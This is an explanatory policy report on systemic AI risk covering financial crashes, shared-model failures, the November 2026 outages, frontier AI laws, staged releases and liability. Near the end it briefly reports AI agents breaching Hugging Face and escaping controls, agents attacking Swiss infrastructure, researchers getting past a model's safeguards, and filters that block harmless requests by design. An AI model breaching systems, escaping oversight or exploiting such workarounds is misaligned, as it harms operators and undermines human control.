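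Quick human approval is hardest to justify when an army has time for a longer check but chooses not to use it. Most targets in a bombing campaign, unlike an incoming missile, will still be there the next day. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system proposes 100 targets a day and 10 are wrong. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each finishes in just over half an hour and catches one error. Officers who spend an hour on each and consult a separate source catch eight. That takes 100 hours of work a day, or 13 officers on eight-hour shifts. An army with only one such officer could approve at most eight targets a day instead of 100.

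## Finance and shared infrastructure: when many automated systems fail together

In the fastest financial markets, programs buy and sell in thousandths of a second, and nobody approves individual trades. The firms that run these programs rely on limits they set beforehand and on someone switching a program off when it goes wrong. Even if each program is safe when its owner tests it alone, many can fail together because they react to one another faster than people can follow, or because they share a model, a data source or a supplier.

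In 2011 two Amazon booksellers used programs to price the same biology book. One program always charged 0.9983 times the other seller's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price, perhaps because its owner planned to buy the cheaper copy if a customer ordered. Each rule made sense on its own, but together they raised the prices by about 27% with each round of updates, and the book reached $23.7 million before anyone noticed. Nobody had to buy the book at that price, but in a financial market other programs may trade at whatever price appears.

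### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices had been falling all day over worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold what they buy for only moments, bought many of the contracts. From 2:41 they tried to sell them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By then, the price had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

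At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

By then the trouble had reached individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving strangely, which was prudent for each firm but left almost no buyers. Some sales went through at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, and shares in the consultancy Accenture briefly sold for one cent. About $1 trillion of market value disappeared, but most prices were back to normal by 3:00.

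Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from earlier levels, but they did not cancel sales at smaller discounts, so those investors bore their losses. Mary Schapiro, then head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), suggested that individual investors could have lost more than $200 million through automatic sell orders alone. Prosecutors later blamed the crash partly on a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel. Economists disagree about how much he contributed.

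From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. The rule that replaced this in 2013 blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price, and pauses trading if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds. The whole market now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Regulators also banned the placeholder prices and required brokers to check orders against automatic limits before sending them to an exchange.

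### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of American share trading, had to update eight servers before the New York Stock Exchange launched a new service. A technician copied the new code to only seven of them, and nobody checked. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. That function was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades years before, so it no longer stopped.

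Starting at 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. At 9:30 the eighth server started trading. Engineers trying to find the fault then removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight stopped the system after about 45 minutes. By then the system had turned 212 customer orders into some four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

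The trading pauses introduced after the flash crash did little to help, and the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. The relevant account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any software that could stop the trading. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule on automatic limits. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million, and a rival took it over the next year. In 2014 the SEC required exchanges and clearing houses to test their systems and report failures, but the requirement did not cover most brokers, including firms like Knight.

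### Ten firms and one model

Knight's error hurt mostly Knight because other brokers had different software. Suppose ten firms each use their own model, and each model independently makes a bad error on 1% of days. The chance that all ten err on the same day is 0.01^10, or one in 100 billion billion. If all ten use one model with the same error rate, they err together on about 1% of days.

Counting each firm's error separately, the average is one error every ten days whether the firms share a model or use separate ones. With separate models, at least one firm errs on nearly 10% of days (1 − 0.99^10), compared with 1% of days with a shared model. But the shared model's bad days are far worse, because all ten firms err at once.

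A small shared weakness is enough to spoil the benefit of separate models. If a tenth of each firm's errors come from a cause common to all ten firms, such as the same faulty data feed, all ten will err on the same day about once every 1,000 days.

Language models from different companies seem to share weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies built them. As models improve, buying from two suppliers may therefore provide less protection than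 it seems to.

The 60% figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong, and better models get fewer wrong. Results on exam questions are also a poor guide to how often two banks' models would misjudge the same loan.

### When agents interact

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, point out that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well. They develop scenarios rather than measurements. In one, agents trading on an electricity grid follow one another or keep prices high without any agreement to do so.

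Experiments have produced similar price effects. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to keep prices high and to punish a competitor's price cut. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. A regulator who inspected either program alone would have found no agreement to fix prices.

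In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of language-model agents share a simulated resource, such as a lake whose fish would recover if the agents didn't catch too many. Even with the best model, the resource survived in fewer than 54% of runs. Newer models may do better.

AI agents can also be less prone to herding than people. In 2025, Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic herding experiments with language models as the traders. The models relied more on their own information, and less on what other traders did, than human participants had. They did herd when told to maximise profit in a setting where copying others was profitable. So AI traders might produce fewer bubbles in ordinary times, but could still all sell at once if they received the same information and reached the same correct conclusion.

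### How much finance depends on a few suppliers

In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, listed dependence on a few suppliers, correlated trading, cyberattacks, and poor models and data among the main AI-related weaknesses. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks. They lacked shared definitions and comparable data, and found it hard to tell which AI services were critical to a firm.

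In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of UK financial firms used AI. A third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% two years earlier. The top three suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Only 2% of uses made decisions fully autonomously, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

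These figures show dependence on suppliers more than dependence on AI decisions, though the survey is two years old and firms have adopted many more agents since. They count how often firms named a supplier and don't measure what would stop working if it failed. Two banks might name the same cloud company, one for its payments and the other for a tool that summarises meetings.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that many firms could misjudge risks in the same way if they used the same few models for lending or trading. It also raised the possibility that trading models could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, but it did not claim that any model had done this.

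### The outages of November 2026

In the week of 12 November 2026, email, flights and bank transfers stopped or slowed down, in what seemed to be a general failure of shared technology. Many people blamed AI. The Financial Times reported that US officials blamed a rush to update software, but the more detailed explanations that followed support that cause for only one of the major outages.

#### Microsoft

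Microsoft (2026) traced its outage to a hidden defect in the servers that direct traffic to its email service. Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage*, dates the defect to an update in July. Tests missed it because they ran mostly on older hardware, and the fault was more likely to appear on newer machines. On 12 November, three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak.

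Overloaded servers stopped responding, and automatic systems redirected their traffic to healthy ones, where it triggered the same defect. About 80% of the servers were eventually affected. Suppose ten servers are each handling 85 requests a second and can each handle up to 100. If one fails, the other nine have to handle about 94 each, which they can. If a second fails, the remaining eight have to handle about 106 each, and they fail too.

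Restored servers often failed again under the accumulated traffic, so engineers had to repair them in groups and return them to service gradually. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

#### The ground stop

On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such halt since the September 2001 attacks. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had destabilised old equipment. The instability reached 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. The network recovered once the contractor, L3Harris, blocked two sites in Texas and Arkansas. The halt and its aftermath disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million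 passengers, according to CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026).

The parties still disagree about the cause. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that an L3Harris technician forced through the installation of a router without knowing that the main fibre-optic line was faulty, and that this set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. According to Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026), HPE, which made the device that L3Harris installed, insists that the device worked as configured. None of these accounts involves AI, and the FAA found no sign of a cyberattack.

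#### Whether AI played a part

| Outage | Stated cause | AI's role on present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12–13 November | Hidden defect under heavy traffic | Microsoft denies any |
| FAA, 13 November | Router work that flooded the network | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug in one of its own systems | None reported |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | None reported |
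| National Security Agency, 17 November | Systems that did not restart after maintenance | Indirect, through security updates |

The outage at the National Security Agency has the clearest link to AI. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, which led to urgent calls for updates in October. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the agency's outage to those updates, after which some systems did "not come back up". It also quotes Microsoft's denial that "AI / agents" caused its outage. The headline of AFP's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) gives two causes. Old infrastructure fits the FAA's outage and AI-driven fixes fit the National Security Agency's, but neither explains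 Microsoft's.

The outages in the week to 16 November were probably a coincidence that affected unusually visible companies. The experts interviewed for *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) mostly doubted a common cause, and the figures also point against one. Americans sent the monitoring site Downdetector nearly six million problem reports that week, the most in a year, but the previous 30 days included only three major outages, compared with a typical five. AI may still have contributed in ways that the companies haven't disclosed. Walker notes that AI helps engineers write code faster than reviewers can check it, and that the homeland security secretary suggested AI systems that change code might be involved.

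JPMorgan's outage also spread less than it appeared to. Customers of several banks had trouble sending money, but JPMorgan said other banks were affected only in their transactions with it (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). The payment network Zelle, which many banks share, kept working. If Zelle had failed, customers of every bank that uses it would have lost the service.

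### Is a common supplier worth the risk?

Critics of concentration often overlook a strong argument for sharing suppliers. A large supplier can afford security staff, spare data centres and months of testing that a small bank can't, and when it fixes a flaw, every customer is protected. If ten small banks each ran their own email servers, some would probably be out of date when the next flaw appeared.

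How much more accurate the shared model must be depends on how damage grows with the number of failures. If ten failures do exactly ten times the damage of one, the ten invented firms should switch to any shared model that is more accurate than their own. Damage usually grows faster than that, because a failed bank's customers can only switch to a bank that is still working. If damage grows with the square of the number of firms that fail, separate models cause an average of 0.109 units of damage a day, and the shared model causes 1 (a 1% chance of 10² units). The shared model would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 0.11% to match the separate models.

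A ninefold improvement is plausible for routine software that a small firm maintains badly, but much less plausible for judgements about loans or markets, where the best model may be only somewhat better than the next one. So it seems reasonable for banks to share an email supplier, but riskier for them to share a model that decides when to sell. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that firms choosing job candidates can make worse choices overall after they all adopt a more accurate algorithm, because they lose the benefit of independent opinions.

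A second language model may be a poor backup where diversity matters, because models often choose the same wrong answer. A simple rule or a trained person will make more mistakes, but probably different ones. Regulators can also supervise suppliers directly. In November 2025, European financial authorities designated 19 technology companies, including the largest cloud providers, as critical suppliers under their oversight.

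### Which safeguards could work outside finance

A trading halt works because a market can safely stop for a few minutes while people or programs reconsider. Air travel can also stop if the aircraft are still on the ground. The FAA's ground stop was costly, but it kept more aircraft from taking off while the network was unstable. A power grid can't pause, because supply and demand must balance at every moment, so operators cut off some districts to keep the rest running. Overloaded computer services can similarly refuse some requests. In the invented ten-server example, if two servers fail, the other eight can keep working if they refuse 50 of the 850 requests, about 6%.

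Trading halts can also make market disruptions worse. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause when shares fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The two thresholds were so close together that investors rushed to sell before the second one, and regulators suspended the scheme after four trading days. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders couldn't value a fund properly while some of its shares were halted, so halts that made sense for each share left the whole market harder to price.

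Automatic limits on volume are easier to transfer. Knight needed software that blocked trading beyond $2 million, and the city finance office needs its bank to block large payments made by the office's model. A benefits office could use the same kind of limit. In the Robodebt scheme, a rule that stopped the letters whenever their weekly number doubled would have forced somebody to justify the increase. The limit has to be outside the system it controls, and people with a target to meet shouldn't be able to lift it.

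An AI model that many organisations share is harder to halt, because switching it off for everyone is itself a common-mode failure. A bank that uses such a model to approve payments needs a backup method for approving urgent ones, and staff who have practised using that backup. Under pressure, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

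## Where governments, developers and deployers can intervene

Different people control each step from an AI model's capability to harm, and each can do something the others can't. A bank can limit what a shared AI model does with its payments, but it can't retrain the model or decide who else may use it. The developer can do both, but it can't make a water company change its passwords.

### Safety frameworks

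A safety framework is a developer's written plan for catastrophic risks. The developer chooses which dangerous abilities to test for and sets a capability threshold for each, the level at which its ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough. It also states what it will do when a model reaches that level, such as adding filters, guarding the model more closely against theft, or releasing it to fewer people.

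These plans change what companies do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it was unsure how much biological risk the model posed. Nobody knows how many attacks such protections have prevented, since a person who is refused may give up or try another model.

Safeguards against misuse also inconvenience honest users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company prepared Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. The company moved staff from other teams to double the number working on cyber safeguards. It also set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that anyone who found a small gap would usually reach only harmless material.

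As an invented example, suppose a model receives a million requests about computer security, 100 of them malicious. A filter that stops 90 of the malicious requests also blocks 1% of the honest ones, or about 10,000. A stricter setting stops 99 but blocks 5% of the honest ones, or about 50,000. The stricter setting therefore blocks roughly 4,400 more honest requests for each extra malicious one it stops. That may be a good trade if a malicious request could let someone shut down a power station, and a poor one if it could only let them deface a website.

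Developers write their own thresholds and usually run their own tests, while their rivals are trying to release first. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. One company's restraint achieves little if the same help is available elsewhere, but if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all.

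### What the law requires on 6 December 2026

Lawmakers have begun to turn these plans into legal requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in US state bills, although the federal government has opposed state efforts to regulate the most capable models.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, are that large developers publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who report violations. Brookings points out that much of it codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. The law still makes a difference because companies can no longer quietly drop these practices.

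The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) does not bind anyone until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers can already register and that the attorney general announced an enforcement team in November.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends the RAISE Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the company sets thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models and manages the risks of using its models internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amended law as closely following California's.

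Neither state sets a minimum level of safety. A developer that follows a weak framework complies with the law, and a New York developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company required to publish a framework.

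The law that Illinois's governor signed in July is the first to require third-party audits of large developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that these companies must let employees report problems anonymously and send those who do monthly updates on what happens next. Auditors paid by the company may be lenient, as some accountants have been, but they can at least check whether the company ran the tests it described.

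The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act. When negotiators agreed on the postponement in May, Tech Jacks Solutions noted that the deal did not change the duties on general-purpose models and that enforcement would begin on 2 August as planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the final text also gives the European Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

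Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have a safety framework that covers four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act another way.

| Rules | Status on 6 December 2026 | Whom they bind | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty |
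|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines since August | Developers on the EU market, with the strictest duties for systemic-risk models | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Developers that sign | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None of its own |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers and deployers of systems for uses such as benefits, hiring and critical infrastructure | Usually 15 days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
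| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with most duties for those with revenue above $500 million | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Begins 1 January 2027 | The same developers as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law, and it may still override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend them for three years. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is persuasive but incomplete, because publishing a plan protects people only if someone outside the company can recognize a bad plan and do something about it.

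### Staged access and the release limits of 2026

Staged access means giving a powerful model to vetted users first, usually defenders, and to everyone else later. Anthropic released its June model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small group of organisations that do defensive security work got Mythos 5, which had fewer. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI likewise offered a limited number of approved organisations versions of its next model that had relaxed safeguards.

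A head start helps only to the extent that defenders use it to fix systems. Suppose they find the flaws and release repairs on the first day. If owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days, 74% are still vulnerable after a 13-day head start and 50% after a 30-day one. If owners fix half every five days, the figures are 16% and less than 2%.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic's release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone, and most users had no access until 1 July.

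Officials had seen a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models such as Kimi K2.7, part of a Chinese open-weight line, could find the same flaws. It trained a new filter that stops the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks ordinary programming work more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

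Most of the technical detail comes from the company that wanted the controls lifted. If its comparison with the weaker models is right, the shutdown withheld very little from attackers, who could have used those models instead. The shutdown led to a better filter, but defenders lost a useful tool for almost three weeks.

In its next, milder intervention, the government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch, the first such request to an American company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that the White House cleared a wider release after technical tests, and the public got the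 model on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. The limit was voluntary, but the request was harder to refuse because the government had forced a rival's models offline two weeks earlier.

Both interventions came before the government had finished designing its own procedure. The president's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asked agencies to set up a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. The order rules out using its section on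 the framework to create a compulsory licence.

On 4 August the White House showed a draft AI model evaluation framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, but said it had no plans to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. An official quoted by The Next Web said the rules' unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

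The government has some reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on published questions, and an attacker could learn from them what worries officials most. Secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify. The White House could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a decision may take and how a company can challenge it. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous or because its developer was out of favour. This is a real concern after a federal judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic over its military contract.

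### The limit set by open-weight models

A developer can close an attacker's account, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Restricting a model's release therefore gives defenders time to prepare only until someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which is long enough to fix many well-maintained systems but too short to replace a hospital's old scanners.

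The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) summarises a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November. The chairs found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

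These proposals would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers and might keep a power company from using a model with a hidden defect. They would do nothing to stop misuse, because federal contract requirements don't apply to criminals who download models. More capable American open models would also give those criminals more options.

Open-weight models also have benefits that the June shutdown made easier to see. A clinic that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to a supplier, and no government order can cut off its access overnight. Researchers can also examine open-weight models directly. Banning them all would give up these substantial benefits to stop the few models that are dangerous.

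It would be more sensible to test a model before its weights are released, on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. The EU's rules already move in this direction by sparing open models some of the paperwork only if they don't pose systemic risk. A developer outside the EU that never offers its model there can ignore those rules, even though people in the EU will still be able to download the weights. An agreement among the few countries where such models are trained, which does not exist now, would close more of the gap.

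### Duties on use

The deployer decides what a system may access. Stix and colleagues recommend that deployers ask whether a task really needs each affordance, list everything the affordance would make possible, and then grant the fewest permissions that get the work done. Security specialists call this least privilege. In the finance office, a model that only compares invoices with orders needs to read both but doesn't need the bank link.

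Limiting an AI system's permissions takes staff time and makes the system somewhat less convenient to use. The best evidence for doing it comes from failures. For example, a narrower access token would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the coding agent had decided. Permissions tend to accumulate because people complain when a system lacks access and rarely notice when it has too much. Stix and colleagues add that future systems might talk poorly informed staff into granting more.

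The EU intends to make some of this compulsory. Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems, such as software that decides benefit claims, will have to keep logs, watch for problems and assign competent people to oversee the systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also softens an existing training duty. Deployers had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding.

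The delay is defensible, because companies would otherwise have spent money guessing what the standards would require. But organisations are already connecting agents to their systems, and many will have built their procedures around those agents by the time the duties begin.

Industry regulators can already act. They understand the settings they oversee far better than AI companies do. A transport regulator, for example, knows what happens when a signal fails. Financial supervisors oversee some technology suppliers, and EU cybersecurity law requires operators of essential services to manage their risks and give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. However, few of these regulators have many AI specialists, and each sees only its own industry. If one model misreads decimal points in hospitals, banks and town halls, three regulators may each record an isolated mistake. The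 military writes most of its own rules, and the AI Act exempts it.

### Repair, spare capacity and recovery

Measures that protect the systems an attack could hit, such as backups and manual operation, work whether or not anyone has identified the attacker, the model or the cause. In March 2019, ransomware spread through the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. The company refused to pay, ran many of its plants by hand and rebuilt its systems from backups. The attack cost it around $70 million, but it kept supplying most of its customers.

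One company's success is weak evidence that backups are enough, since others with backups have fared badly. A backup helps only if the attacker can't reach it and staff know how to restore it. The easiest way to test this is to switch to the backup on a quiet Sunday and see what breaks. Many organisations never do, because they would be slightly embarrassed if the exercise failed and would have nothing to show for it if it succeeded.

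Spare capacity has a similar problem. A second pump costs money every year and may never run, so a utility under pressure to cut bills will be tempted to do without it. Governments sometimes overcome this by making everyone in an industry share the cost. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency, for instance, must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. A comparable rule for water or payments might require operators to show once a year that they can run for a set number of days without their main supplier. This would raise prices a little, and operators might rehearse only the failures the inspector expected.

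Speeding up repairs requires helping the system owners who are slowest to make them. The president's June order tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to make security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. It also creates a clearinghouse in which government and industry check newly found flaws and coordinate repairs. But the only grants it mentions are for people who develop AI tools to detect flaws, and only if existing programmes have money left. It mentions none for installing updates, so a clinic's part-time technician gets more updates to install without extra hours to do it.

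### Incident reports, liability and insurance

Reporting a failure can prevent it from happening again elsewhere. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent NASA confidential accounts of near misses in return for some protection from penalties. Flying has become much safer since then, though much of the improvement came from better aircraft and training.

The state AI laws require fewer reports than their titles suggest. New York and California both count the theft of a model, or loss of control of one, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone would not trigger a report. The EU code is stricter, and gives its signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model.

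Other developers could learn most from near misses such as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the three similar cases that Anthropic later confirmed. No injuries have been reported. The New York definition would cover these cases only if the model had deceived its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

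New York will keep incident reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary isn't due until 2028. Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank but leaves other states and the public uninformed. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sending the reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

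Existing regulators can also investigate. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from both companies on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) adds that the commission has since sought testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. The commission has not accused anyone of breaking the law. It is using its ordinary power to police unfair or deceptive practices, so a safety promise published under state law could become evidence against a company that breaks it. One risk is that companies respond by promising less.

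Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm that no regulator has anticipated. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products will cover software, including AI. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The rules cover injuries and damage to private property, but not a business's losses. New York's AI law gives victims no new right to sue, but it doesn't change their existing rights.

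Lawsuits work best for moderate harm with a clear cause. After a cyberattack, fault is hard to assign because the developer can blame an attacker who can't be found, and the victim may not have installed security updates. In a catastrophe, the damage could also exceed everything the developer owns. A developer worth $20 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay at most a fifth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent damage on that scale.

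Insurers could make up part of the difference and demand precautions in return, as they do with sprinklers in warehouses. But they are wary of losses that hit all their customers at once. After NotPetya, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Merck won on appeal in 2023 and later settled with the remaining insurers. By then, Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to exclude severe state-backed cyberattacks from their policies. American nuclear operators have to pool their insurance, but even that pool provides only about $16 billion. Above some level of damage, the government is the insurer even if it hasn't planned to be, so it has good reason to insist on precautions.

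### Regulate models or regulate uses?

People who want to regulate models argue that inspectors could realistically visit the handful of companies that train the most capable ones, but not the millions of organisations that use them. They also stress that a developer can't take back a model once its weights are public, so any check has to happen before then.

People who would rather regulate uses of AI than the models themselves argue that the harm depends on the setting, which a developer can't test. A model that can find software flaws can help repair a hospital's software or break into it. Restricting the model hinders both uses, whereas a hospital regulator can require backups without restricting it. Most people who understand pumps, benefit claims or disease outbreaks also don't work at AI companies.

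The agents that attacked Swiss infrastructure operators exploited weak passwords and publicly known flaws, which makes their attacks a fair test of where to intervene in cybersecurity. Limits on the newest models would probably have made little difference, because older and open-weight models can exploit such weaknesses too. Duties on the deployer would also have failed, because the deployer was the attacker and would not have complied. A rule requiring the operators to install updates and ask for a second proof of identity might well have kept the agents out. Supporters of use-based rules generally favour regulating the industry under attack in this way, so the case supports their position.

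If the agents had instead used flaws that only a brand-new model could find, they could have broken in even if the operators had followed every rule. Delaying the model's release by a few weeks while defenders used it would then have been more useful than those rules.

In a biological case, a trained biologist might ask a model for help with a dangerous project and then order DNA. Rules for deployers would again not stop someone who means to kill. Synthesis screening may catch the order if the supplier does it, but not if the biologist already has the material. The developer may have the earliest chance to notice because it can see the conversations. A laboratory inspector could not have seen those behind the five cases that Anthropic disrupted. A late response also does more harm than in cybersecurity, because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software repair.

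So the case for regulating models is considerably stronger in biology, especially for the decision to publish a model's weights. Current American policy wrongly puts cybersecurity first. Under the June order, the government chooses which models to test based only on their hacking abilities. The state laws do cover biological weapons, but they let the developer set the threshold and judge whether its model has crossed it.

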